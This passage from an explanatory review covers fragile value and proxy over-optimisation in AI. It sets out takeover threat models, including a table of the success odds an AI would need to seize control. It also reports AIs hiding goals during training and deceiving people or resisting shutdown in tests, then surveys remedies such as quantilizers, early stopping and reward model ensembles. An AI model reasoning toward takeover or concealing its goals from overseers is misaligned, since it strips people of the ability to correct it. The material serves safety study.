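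Barnett's proposal would also make GPT-4's judgement a new proxy. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, optimising against the reward models improved the answers at first, then made them worse. A model that judges ordinary outcomes as well as most people do might fail in the same way when a much stronger optimiser searches for the outcomes the model rates highest.

### From a neglected value to a worthless future

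An AI that pursues the wrong goal would not necessarily make the future almost worthless, as the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in a review of Grace's essay and the debate it had started. If nobody with human values directs the future, nobody optimises it for those values, but things that nobody optimised can still be good. For example, a wild meadow can be beautiful although nobody arranged it.

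Turner supplies the missing premise that goals compete for resources, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also rely on. A world that is decent by human standards needs resources, and an agent would best achieve most other goals by not spending them on what people care about. An AI that doesn't care about the meadow might therefore build over it.

The premise weakens if the AI doesn't want many resources. An AI that wants to make at least one paperclip seems to leave nearly all resources for other uses. One reply is that it might keep acquiring resources to become slightly more certain that the paperclip exists and will survive. This reply assumes that the AI cares about tiny gains in certainty and sees no downside to pursuing them.

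The danger also depends on what people value. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, as long as making the paperclips caused no suffering. That person has far fewer wrong goals to fear than someone who wants a flourishing civilisation.

Turner also describes fragility as how sensitive the value of the outcome is to changes in the goals of whoever shapes the future, under a particular assumption about how goals lead to outcomes. Two people who agree about human values may still disagree about fragility because one imagines a single AI taking control overnight and the other imagines thousands of systems that people keep correcting. They then disagree about how AI will develop, although their argument looks like a dispute about values.

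A commenter on the review preferred to leave those assumptions out and describe which errors matter. Suppose the best future is worth 100, and a mistaken goal can shift the outcome away from it in two ways. A shift of size a in the style of buildings lowers the value by 0.1 × a², and a shift of size b in how much control people have over their lives lowers it by 50 × b². A shift of 1 therefore lowers the value by 0.1 in the first case and 50 in the second. If laws or other limits keep the AI from affecting people's control over their lives, even a large error about buildings does little harm. We can first study which errors do the most harm, then ask which of them a particular kind of AI could make.

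### Why an AI might try to take over

A wrong goal can do the most damage if the AI takes control of the world, but fragility is relevant to this danger in more than one way. In 2024, Carlsmith separated the question of how good the future would be after a takeover from whether an AI would attempt one. If an AI has already taken over, fragility matters directly, because the AI may optimise the world for something people find worthless. This was Yudkowsky's original concern.

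Suppose instead that an AI hasn't taken over but could do so very easily, by many different methods. Fragile value is then hardly needed to explain a takeover. The AI might expect to get 99% of what it wants under human control and still take over for the last 1%, since it would lose almost nothing by trying. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies about as well to an AI with perfect values, because that AI could do more good if it were in charge. Yudkowsky has described a "sovereign" AI of this kind, which would want exactly what people would want on reflection and would not accept human attempts to stop it. Solving the problem of fragile value would then give humanity a benevolent ruler but would not prevent a takeover.

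However, an AI with good values might refuse to seize control. It could care about fairness, legitimate government or a world with many independent centres of power, and might therefore reject every method of takeover. The argument that any capable AI would seize control works only if the AI has no such commitments or can find a way around them.

If a takeover attempt might fail, the AI has to consider how satisfied it would be with humans in charge, how much it would gain from success, how bad failure would be and how much it dislikes what it would have to do. The table shows the chance of success it would need for an attempt to be worthwhile, assuming that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. In the last column, the AI objects to the lying or violence involved, which lowers the value of any attempt by 0.2.

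| Value to the AI of leaving humans in charge | Chance needed without objections | Chance needed with objections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | No chance is high enough |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 21% |

Fragility matters here because, if people would find the AI's ideal future worthless, the AI may find theirs worthless too. If humans used advanced technology to optimise the universe for human flourishing, it would contain very few paperclips. An AI that wanted paperclips would then be in the bottom row and might attempt a takeover even if it was likely to fail.

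An AI with different values might still do fairly well by those values if humans stay in control. It may care mainly about the next few months, in which case it loses little if humans fill distant galaxies with people in a million years. It may get nearly all the satisfaction it can from a small amount of resources, which humans could spare. Or the humans in charge may not optimise the future very hard for anything. Carlsmith also suggests that people could make credible commitments to share power with AIs, so that an AI wouldn't regard human control as a catastrophe.

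Grace's essay considers a different possibility, in which no AI takes over suddenly but AI systems gradually make more of the world's decisions. The outcome then depends on whether people correct the systems faster than the systems gain influence. Suppose AI makes 1% of important decisions today and that share doubles every year, reaching 100% in a little under seven years. If people halve the error in the systems' goals every year, 1% of the original error will remain by then. If each halving takes two years, 10% will remain.

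Grace points out that the world already contains companies, political movements and individuals whose aims differ from what is good for everyone. Law and social pressure restrain them, though imperfectly. She thinks the errors that remain in AI systems might leave people with a "wondrous utopia" that merely falls short of the best possible one. Critics reply that advanced AI may be humanity's last good chance to correct its course, so even small errors could become permanent. Another reply is that an AI could hide its real goal during training. People would then see good behaviour and stop correcting it, even if its goal were completely wrong.

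### Several powers instead of one

Carlsmith says he hasn't found a strong argument for the common view that fragile value is less worrying if several AIs share control of the future. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, a hundred AIs with different goals might divide it into regions of paperclips, staples and drawing pins. The result would be more varied but perhaps no better for people.

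Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one of them cares about something people value. Suppose one AI out of a hundred has good values and receives 1% of the universe. If value grows in proportion to resources, people get about 1% of the possible value. But if a common-sense utopia in a small region is already close to the best possible outcome, 1% of the universe is more than enough. If value is fragile in a strict sense, though, an AI with merely similar values may not help, and one of the hundred would have to match human values almost exactly.

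The AIs could also bargain until they behaved like a single agent. For example, if one wants to use a star for computing and another wants to study it, they may agree on a plan that suits both better than fighting. Yudkowsky expects capable agents to coordinate well enough to act as one. The combined agent would still optimise only for its members' values. Whether real AIs would reach such agreements is an empirical question, and AIs that couldn't trust one another might waste much of their power on conflict.

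Carlsmith has trouble thinking of a convincing example in which competition keeps each AI from reaching the extremes at which proxies fail. An AI with a tenth of the universe can still look for the best possible use of its tenth. A commenter suggests a more promising idea, imagining agents that want others to control their own affairs. Such agents might help one another keep that control, so a person could do well without having the same values as any of them.

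People can sometimes do well even when their own values don't determine what happens. One commenter on Carlsmith's work imagines a world where everyone wants food for themselves and nobody cares whether others starve. Each person would be badly off if someone else had total control, but they could all support building an AI that fed everyone. This depends on people having enough power to insist on being included. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that if agents indifferent to human welfare hold nearly all the power, people will probably fare badly, however many such agents there are.

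### Other people's values

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith develops the objection that if slightly different values lead to worthless futures, other people should be dangerous too. The argument about extremes leaves open how similar two sets of values must be before it is safe to optimise for one of them. Some of his friends wouldn't mind repeating a perfect experience forever, and others would accept a pleasant life in a simulation. Yudkowsky says that such a future would lose almost everything of value. By that standard, optimising for these people's values would be roughly as bad as optimising for paperclips.

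Moral theories that agree about ordinary life can also recommend very different futures. The writer Scott Alexander compares them to train lines that share a track through a city and then go to opposite ends of the map. A classical utilitarian and someone who cares only about reducing suffering might support the same hospital. With unlimited power, the utilitarian would fill the universe with happiness, while the other might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Even one person's values change over time, so if the smallest difference in values were fatal, a woman who wanted a good future couldn't trust herself after reading a book that changed her mind.

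The conclusion that everyone else would also ruin the future is so strange that it may be evidence against the fragility of value. It could also mean that people should worry more about one another. Carlsmith doesn't claim this himself, and he thinks many people would produce something far better than paperclips. He wants anyone who finds the argument convincing for AIs to explain why it doesn't apply to humans.

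One answer is that people would come to agree if they had enough time and information to reflect. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Whether people would agree is also a separate question from whether value is fragile. They might reach slightly different values that all lead to good futures, or they might reach identical values even though any small difference would have been disastrous. Someone who relies on agreement to protect people from one another needs evidence that it would happen.

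Humans also have similar brains, bodies and upbringings, so their values probably differ less from one another's than from an AI's. Carlsmith accepts that this difference is relevant, but it only explains why AI is more dangerous than humans. Showing that humans are safe would also require knowing how much people's values can differ before optimising for one person's values destroys what others value.

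A more direct answer is that people care about what others want. Suppose Alice and Bob have different ideas of a good life, but Alice also wants Bob to have a life that is good by his own standards. If she becomes extremely powerful and optimises for her values, she will make Bob's life better too, however far she takes the optimisation. This protects Bob only if Alice still cares about him after reflecting on her values, and cares enough for this to compete with her other aims. She must also let Bob decide what counts as a good life for him, since otherwise she may optimise for her own mistaken idea of what he wants.

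Carlsmith adds that human societies have never depended on everyone having identical values. Laws, elections and the ability to resist restrain individuals, so people rarely find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. The danger from AI therefore seems to be partly a problem of concentrated power. But recognising this doesn't remove the danger, because a sufficiently capable AI could escape the limits that restrain people.

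A commenter on his essay argues that adding powerful agents with different values can't always be bad. If it were, population growth would make people worse off by reducing each person's share of power. Yet a world of 8 billion people may well be better to live in than one of 800 million, because there are more people to trade with and to invent things. Another commenter replies that a larger population can help because most people care somewhat about others and follow rules even when nobody is watching. If nine-tenths of the population would lie, steal and kill whenever they could get away with it, more people would not be an advantage. Whether more AIs would be good or bad for people therefore depends on what those AIs are like as well as how many there are.

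### Strange drives instead of small mistakes

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on the idea of an almost correct goal. Carlsmith quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says current methods are so poor that "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". Yudkowsky no longer expects an AI that has nearly all of human value but lacks, say, music or freedom. He expects parts of the AI's goal to look roughly right in training but to be maximised by outcomes very different from what the designers hoped for.

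According to Carlsmith, the book argues that training gives AIs a complicated mixture of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. The book compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it did so by giving them a desire for sex, which modern people can satisfy without having children by using contraception. It also gave them tastes that led to ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from their ancestors' diet. New technology could similarly give an AI ways to satisfy its drives that have little to do with what its designers intended.

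The book also argues that at least one of these drives will probably be open-ended, so that more resources will always satisfy it a little better. This is plausible if there are many independent drives. With 100 such drives, each with a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 99.4%. But training might give an AI only a few drives, and drives that develop together may not be independent.

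Carlsmith accepts that AIs may have strange motives, and that strongly optimising a slightly wrong long-term goal would probably ruin the future. But he argues that although an open-ended drive gives an AI some reason to take over, its other motives may outweigh that reason. A person may always want more money and still not rob a bank, because she thinks robbery is wrong or fears prison. The book's conclusion follows more easily if an AI could take over with almost no effort or risk. Carlsmith doubts that AIs only moderately more capable than today's could do so.

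He also thinks that developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, instead of AIs that could rule the universe well. Suppose an AI has learned a concept similar to honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". The two agree in training and differ in some unusual cases. If the AI tried to make the universe as schmonest as possible, the difference could be disastrous. But if it only refuses to take actions that are not schmonest, the difference matters only when it considers an action that is schmonest but seriously dishonest. Two people whose ideas of honesty differ slightly can usually trust each other for the same reason.

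This is a good reason to expect rules about actions to tolerate more error than long-term goals do. But a strong optimiser might look for exactly the cases where a rule fails, and a low error rate may not be enough when many tempting plans break the rule. Suppose an AI ranks its plans by profit and chooses the best one that its idea of honesty allows. If the ten most profitable plans are all dishonest, and the AI has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each dishonest plan, there is about a 10% chance that it will approve at least one. If the thousand most profitable plans are dishonest, the chance is over 99.99%.

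Carlsmith recognises the problem that researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour". An AI that won't lie may find a harmful plan that technically involves no lies. Giving the rule against lying more weight doesn't fix this, because the AI can follow the rule perfectly and still do harm. A very heavy weight could also make the AI useless, because it would avoid any action with the slightest chance of breaking the rule. Carlsmith thinks the danger is much greater if the AI has many ways to take over than if it has only a few.

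Carlsmith cites as evidence how well existing systems behave in situations somewhat unlike their training. He complains that people often treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. When he wrote, he had seen AIs deceive people and resist being shut down in tests, but mostly for reasons humans could recognise, such as completing a task or protecting a learned value. He hadn't seen especially worrying cases of an AI doing so for a very strange long-term goal. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a much more capable AI will constantly face situations unlike its training, so we can learn little about it from how today's AIs behave. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid a sudden change in the situations AIs face by testing each more capable system before giving it opportunities to do serious harm. He still considers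 it extremely dangerous to rely on very powerful AIs whose motives nobody understands.

### Whether AI systems maximise a fixed goal

Most models in this debate describe an agent that tries to maximise one fixed function. A training process does something like this when it adjusts a network to raise a score. But the resulting network doesn't have to pursue a high score, just as people shaped by natural selection don't have to pursue as many descendants as possible.

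Yudkowsky has defended the assumption with *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent will waste resources unless it acts as if it were maximising a consistent function. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. She has an apple and will pay a penny to exchange it for a cherry, another penny to exchange that for a banana, and a third to get her apple back. She has lost three pennies and gained nothing. On this view, a very capable agent would notice such losses and change its preferences to avoid them.

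Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about real AIs. Someone who refuses to lie today, even if it means she will tell five lies tomorrow, isn't trying to minimise the total number of lies, but her preferences at any one moment may still be consistent. She can be described as maximising one function today and a different one tomorrow, and he sees nothing in the theorems that rules this out. The losses from inconsistency may also be small. A person who wants to succeed will often gain more from practising public speaking than from removing every contradiction in her preferences.

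The assumption that an AI maximises something is also trivially true if any function counts, because for any sequence of actions we can invent a function that gives its highest score to exactly that sequence. Even a rock maximises a function that rewards lying still. The assumption is useful only if the function is simple enough for us to predict what the AI will do, especially in new situations.

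Current language models don't fit the idea of a system with a single fixed goal very well. Carlsmith describes them as pursuing different aims depending on their instructions, and sometimes switching between recognisable personalities. If a user asks a model to increase a company's profits over the next year, it may plan how to do that without pursuing profits in any other conversation. His evidence is about behaviour, so it can't rule out a hidden goal that the model would pursue in other circumstances.

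Companies have commercial reasons to build AIs that pursue goals over long periods, and such systems will resemble maximisers more closely. Carlsmith accepts this but distinguishes a goal that lasts for years from a wish to control the whole future of the universe, for which he sees much less commercial demand. He also wants the long-term planning to come from following instructions, so that an AI would stop pursuing profit when its users told it to. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that training can reliably produce that kind of motive, and this is one of the main differences between their views.

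An AI without a fixed goal can still destroy what a proxy leaves out, because the instructions it follows may be proxies. If a manager asks an AI to raise a hospital's patient numbers without mentioning quality of care, the AI may follow the instruction skilfully and make care worse. An AI that understood and cared about the manager's purpose would ask before doing this. If it cared only about the literal instruction, the harm would depend on how hard it pursued the number and how soon someone could stop it.

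## Limiting or correcting the optimisation

Designers can try to prevent the harm by making one of the argument's premises false. They can build systems that don't optimise very strongly, so that the premise about advanced AI no longer holds. They can stop a strong optimiser from changing the components its goal leaves out. Or they can reduce what the goal leaves out, by revising it during use or by combining several goals.

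### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2015 that an AI could choose a fairly good action instead of the best one. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, a way of choosing actions that people already trust, such as the choices a competent person would make. It ranks these actions by their proxy scores and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it tends towards choosing the highest-scoring action that the person might take.

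MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose that D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and c(a) is the harm it does that the proxy doesn't count. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so choosing only from it multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q. The quantilizer's probability of taking any action, Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q, and

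Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under its base distribution. If the base distribution is the behaviour of an ordinary trader with a one in a million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which trades are dangerous.

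A quantilizer is a good defence against a proxy that badly overrates a few states. At the railway junction with 20 switches, a maximiser chooses the crash if the proxy wrongly gives it the highest score. If the base distribution makes all 1,048,576 settings equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 10,486 and causes the crash about once in 10,486 tries. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to use designs like this rather than rely only on training and pre-deployment tests.

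No rule that keeps harm within 1/q times the base level, whichever actions turn out to be harmful, achieves a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. Such a rule can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, because that action might be the only harmful one. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within this limit by taking the highest-scoring action as often as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on.

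The guarantee assumes that the effects the proxy ignores are never good. The forum post *When to use quantilization* describes this as the original setting for quantilizers. If uncounted benefits could cancel uncounted harms, the base distribution might do no harm on average while the quantilizer selected mostly harmful actions.

### What a quantilizer gives up

Choosing q to get a higher score also weakens the limit on harm. We calculated the figures in the table by assuming that the proxy scores of the base actions follow a standard normal distribution, and that true value is the proxy score minus an uncounted harm that averages 0.02.

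| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20 | −16.6 |

Each tenfold reduction in q adds less to the score than the last but allows ten times as much harm. If the average harm were 2 instead of 0.02, no value of q would guarantee noticeably more than imitation does. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing is best when some actions are fairly common under the base distribution and much better than its average, and that imitation is best otherwise.

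The limit applies to rare successes as well as rare disasters. If a competent researcher has a one in a million chance of finding a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates her has at most a one in ten thousand chance. A maximiser might find the cure every time. The quantilizer has to limit both brilliant and catastrophic plans because it can't distinguish them when the proxy scores both highly.

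Using a quantilizer repeatedly weakens the guarantee, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Over 10,000 trades, a trader with a one in a million chance of causing a crash each time has about a 1% chance of causing at least one. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the chance could be as high as 63%. The guarantee weakens further when actions are harmful only in sequence. If a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row and a person has a 1% chance of taking each one, the probability that she takes all ten is 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take all ten with certainty, if each is in the top 1% of the options at that point.

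It could instead choose a whole ten-step plan at once, which would limit the probability to 10⁻¹⁸. But it would then pick once from the top 1% of plans instead of ten times from the top 1% of actions, so it would lose much of the improvement from repeated selection.

The main objection is that the base distribution has to be safe, including in its rarest actions. People might see nothing wrong in a few thousand of a trader's decisions, but that is little evidence about actions she would take one time in a million. Her actions may also be safe only on her scale. If thousands of machines copy the best 1% of her trades, they may cause a crash that none of them could cause alone.

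### Goldilocks' law

A designer who knows very little about true value can still benefit from some optimisation. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' law*. For any amount of information, however small, an agent can do better on average than the best policy chosen with no information, given some proxy containing no more than that amount and some level of optimisation pressure above zero.

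In their model, the agent starts with an equal chance of following any of the policies that look best when it knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. It then shifts probability towards policies with higher expected proxy scores, but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from its starting distribution. The law requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others.

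Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random is worth 0.5 on average. A proxy that ranks the better policy higher 60% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits of information. If an agent under moderate optimisation pressure chooses the policy the proxy ranks higher 73% of the time, its expected value rises to about 0.55.

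Slight pressure improves the true value if the proxy and true value tend to rise together across the starting policies, even if very strong pressure would be disastrous. The faulty proxy for the four-setting railway junction does not meet this condition when all four settings start out equally likely. It scores the crash so highly that even slight pressure makes matters worse.

The law is therefore a claim about some proxy and some amount of pressure. It doesn't help a designer find either, and the gain may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also point out that restricting an agent's abilities limits the good it can do, so they would prefer a way to reduce the danger without making the agent less capable.

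### When to stop training

*Early stopping* means ending the optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring true value during training.

They describe behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation. Average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true value each have a direction in which reward rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the two directions. Training moves towards higher proxy scores until it reaches a limit on what the system can do, then turns to move along that limit. True value can't fall as long as training moves within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. Beyond that angle it might fall, so the rule is to stop training.

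On the content platform, whose proxy omits diversity and well-being, the angle between the two directions is 45°. The optimiser's path from (2, 2, 6, 6) has turned by 45° when it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state the platform can achieve, and the rule stops it there.

In this case, the rule still works well if managers are moderately wrong about the angle. Managers who believed it was 60° would stop at about (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6), with a true value of 19.5 out of a possible 20. Managers who believed it was 30° would stop at about (6.1, 6.1, 3.5, 3.5), with a true value of 19.3. But if they thought the proxy was perfect, they would never stop, and the true value would end at 14.1.

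Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in small simulated environments. Without it, optimising the proxy eventually reduced true reward in roughly a fifth of their experiments. Early stopping prevented this decline, but it often missed reward that further training would have gained, because it is designed for the worst true reward consistent with the angle between the proxy and true reward. Its main weakness is that designers need an upper limit on that angle, and they can't estimate one for components of the true reward they have forgotten.

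### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers can also penalise a system for moving away from behaviour they trust. The usual KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because a system can gain an enormous score from answers it gives very rarely. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposes penalising the *χ² divergence* instead. This measure squares the relative change in each outcome's probability and averages the result over the original behaviour.

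Their guarantee depends on the correlation r between the proxy and true value under the original behaviour. If g is the gain in the proxy, then

gain in true value ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r,

where both gains are in units of the standard deviation under the original behaviour. The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to true value and an error uncorrelated with it. A change in behaviour can raise the average error by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any gain in the proxy beyond what the error could explain must therefore come from true value.

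For a quantilizer, the χ² divergence from the base distribution is 1/q − 1. If the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed, q = 0.1 guarantees a gain in true value of about half a standard deviation. With q = 0.01, the formula guarantees no gain and allows a loss of up to 1.9 standard deviations. Even a correlation of 0.9 therefore justifies only mild selection if nothing else is known about the proxy's errors.

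The χ² penalty also closes the loophole in the KL penalty, provided the errors have finite variance. A language model might exploit heavy-tailed errors by giving extreme answers 1% of the time, when the original model gave them about twice in ten billion. Its KL divergence from the original model would be only 0.17, but its χ² divergence would be about 470,000, so the χ² penalty would far outweigh the gain in score.

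Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to both a system's actions and the situations it gets into. A driver who turns the wheel one degree further than usual at every moment has hardly changed her actions, but she will soon drive off the road. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language models trained on human feedback, their penalty prevented over-optimisation better than a KL penalty on actions.

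The guarantee is weakest for systems that do something very new, and people often want a capable AI because it can do such things. Designers also have to estimate the correlation by judging true value in at least some cases. They can do this under the original behaviour, before the system has done anything strange, but if the people judging those cases overlook a component of value, they will overestimate the correlation.

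### The case for a limit set in advance

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because they can't calculate in advance where it will start to do harm. People may write down the wrong goal, but Maier and colleagues also reject the common assumption that a trained system fulfils the goal it was given. A network can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, it learns from a finite set of examples, and training stops short of the best solution. For example, a network that learns to recognise insects from photographs may associate them with leaves and fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background.

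Data can also change in response to the system. When a recommendation algorithm changes what people like, the data its designers collected before its release no longer describe its users. Maier and colleagues expect this effect to grow as AI systems gain influence, though they leave it out of their main argument.

Maier and colleagues add that restrictions on a system's independence rule out some high-scoring behaviour, so strong optimisation favours systems that resist them. If people lose control as a result, they can't return to an earlier version and try again. Maier and colleagues therefore want to limit optimisation before anyone observes a failure.

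A developer who can't locate the breaking point can't show that a particular limit is below it. The limit might be so strict that it sacrifices great benefits for no reason, or so loose that it comes too late. One of the errors they list, training that stops short of the best solution, may also be protective because it puts less pressure on the proxy. Their argument supports caution about further optimisation, but turning it into a rule would require an estimate of how the error behaves, such as the angle or correlation used in the methods above.

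### Leaving the omitted components alone

A strong optimiser does less harm if it can't affect what its goal leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that keeps every omitted component unchanged, and whose proxy is true value calculated with those components at their starting levels. Any increase in the proxy is then an equal increase in true value, so over-optimisation can't happen.

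On the content platform, an agent that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) and leaves diversity and well-being at 6 can raise revenue and engagement quality to about 3.7 each. This raises true value from 16 to 19.5, which is most of the possible improvement. The method does less well when the omitted components start low. From (2, 2, 2, 2), true value reaches only 17.6, because diversity and well-being stay at 2 although the platform could provide much more of both.

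The hard part is requiring an agent to leave something alone without saying what it is. Designers can't list the values missing from the proxy as things to protect, because they forgot those values or couldn't measure them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe earlier proposals that restrict changes to the world as a whole. One penalises an AI for making the world differ from how it would have been if the AI had not existed. Another learns from demonstrations which side effects to avoid. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that making such methods robust will remain difficult.

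A penalty on every change would make almost any AI useless, because even moving a chair changes the positions of countless air molecules. Someone has to decide which changes count, and that decision depends on knowing what people care about. A measure of impact can therefore leave out the same values as the proxy. It can still help if designers find it easier to recognise large disturbances than to list everything a disturbance might damage.

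### Changing the proxy during optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a designer who can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. Replacing the proxy changes the premise that the goal omits some components, because a component that one proxy omits can appear in the next. But such interaction isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case an agent could destroy an enormous amount of an omitted component for a tiny gain in its score before anyone intervened. Only switching it off immediately would guarantee no loss.

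They therefore assume that the agent is *efficient*, which means that it doesn't waste resources. It may reduce an omitted component only to pay for something the proxy includes. The designer chooses what to include by looking at each component's *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = increase in true value per extra unit of the component / increase in resource use per extra unit of the component.

Sensitivity is roughly how much people would gain from devoting slightly more resources to a component. On the content platform, it is 1 divided by twice the component's level. At (2, 2, 6, 6), the sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being. At (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7), the order is reversed, so the platform should promote diversity and well-being.

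If the proxy includes the most sensitive components and the agent stays close enough to its present state, any improvement in the proxy also improves true value. The designer can then update the proxy and repeat. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. If the platform's proxy score rises from 4 by 1 point a week, true value peaks after six weeks. Managers who review the platform once a year will find it near its final state, with almost no diversity or well-being left.

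This scheme can also stop before it reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can include only two components and the platform is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2). Three components are then tied for the highest sensitivity, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. True value at this point is 19.2, slightly below the maximum of 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result by combining the two methods. At each step, the proxy includes the most sensitive component and the least sensitive one, and the agent leaves all the others unchanged. If value and resource use behave smoothly and show the right kind of diminishing returns, the process converges to the best feasible state. The table shows this process for the platform, with each step continuing until the proxy reaches its maximum.

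| Components in the proxy | Resulting state | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | (5.5, 2, 5.5, 6) | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | (5.5, 4.5, 5.5, 4.5) | 19.9 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | (5, 5, 5.5, 4.5) | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Neth objects that this scheme needs measurements the designers don't have, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. The second step adds community well-being to the proxy, but the designers originally left it out because they couldn't measure it. Calculating sensitivity also requires knowing how true value responds to each component. And the agent has to hold the remaining components constant, even if nobody can measure those either. Neth adds that the convergence result relies on compactness, which he considers too strong a condition.

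People may know which component they would most like to improve without being able to say how much true value the world contains, which partly answers this objection. A tired worker knows that she needs rest more than money, although she couldn't give either a score. That helps a designer decide what to include, but an agent still can't promote rest without some way to measure it.

Neth proposes a weaker rule, which he calls "chill optimization". The designer builds the best proxy available, lets the optimisation run, stops it when true value starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. The designer only needs to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse. The rule doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, because true value might start falling immediately. But it avoids a long decline if people notice the fall in time and can stop the system.

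Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the goal while the agent works. The designer could respond to what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. This could require much less information. Suppose again that outcomes are sorted into a million piles, that only one pile will be available, and that a safe goal needs about 4 bits for each pile it has to cover. A goal fixed in advance needs about 4 million bits. If the designer can wait until the agent has found out which pile is available, about 4 bits are enough. But she then has to judge the outcomes in that pile correctly, which may be hard if a very capable agent has found options unlike anything she has seen.

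### Using several proxies

If a single proxy is unreliable, a designer can train several and trust a high score only when they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests this with groups of reward models. One method uses the lowest score any model gives an answer. Another uses the average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

Their experiments followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. In some tests, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Using these cautious scores to select the best of many answers almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the final result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

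The method works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five proxies for the junction with 20 switches gives random scores to a random 1% of the settings. A strong optimiser of any one proxy does no better than chance on average. If the optimiser instead uses the lowest of the five scores, a setting can be overrated only if all five proxies are wrong about it. The chance of this happening for even one of the million settings is about one in 10,000.

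Accounting for uncertainty about the exchange rate between values can help in a similar way. Suppose a restaurant's designers don't know whether its true value is m + 3s or 3m + s, where m stands for meals and s for satisfaction, and the budget limits them to m² + s² ≤ 100. An agent that optimises the wrong formula gets 60% of the achievable value. If it instead maximises the lower of the two scores, it produces 7.1 units of each and gets 89% whichever formula is right. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training method that maximises the lowest reward across the possible true goals.

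Combining proxies doesn't protect a component that all of them omit, and Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss what nobody is able to measure. For example, five reward models that score each answer separately will all ignore how much a language model's answers vary. They may agree while that variety disappears, so their agreement doesn't show that the optimisation is safe. If the combined score improves whenever the agent has more resources to spend on what the score includes, strong optimisation will still take those resources from whatever all the proxies omit.

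Coste and colleagues couldn't detect this kind of failure, because their stand-in for true value was also a reward model. Designers can reduce the risk by combining proxies from different sources, such as revenue, user surveys and expert reviews, though each new source helps only if it captures something the others miss. Neth mentions a similar suggestion that governments use several indicators instead of relying on GDP.

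### Which remedies need early warning

Neth's stopping rule relies on people noticing a decline before it becomes serious, but the effects of optimisation may take time to appear. The platform's true value peaks at 20, when its proxy score is 10. If the score rises by 1 point a week, managers who see the effects three weeks late will stop at a score of 13, when true value has fallen to about 18.6. With a four-week delay, they will stop at 14, when it has fallen to 16.

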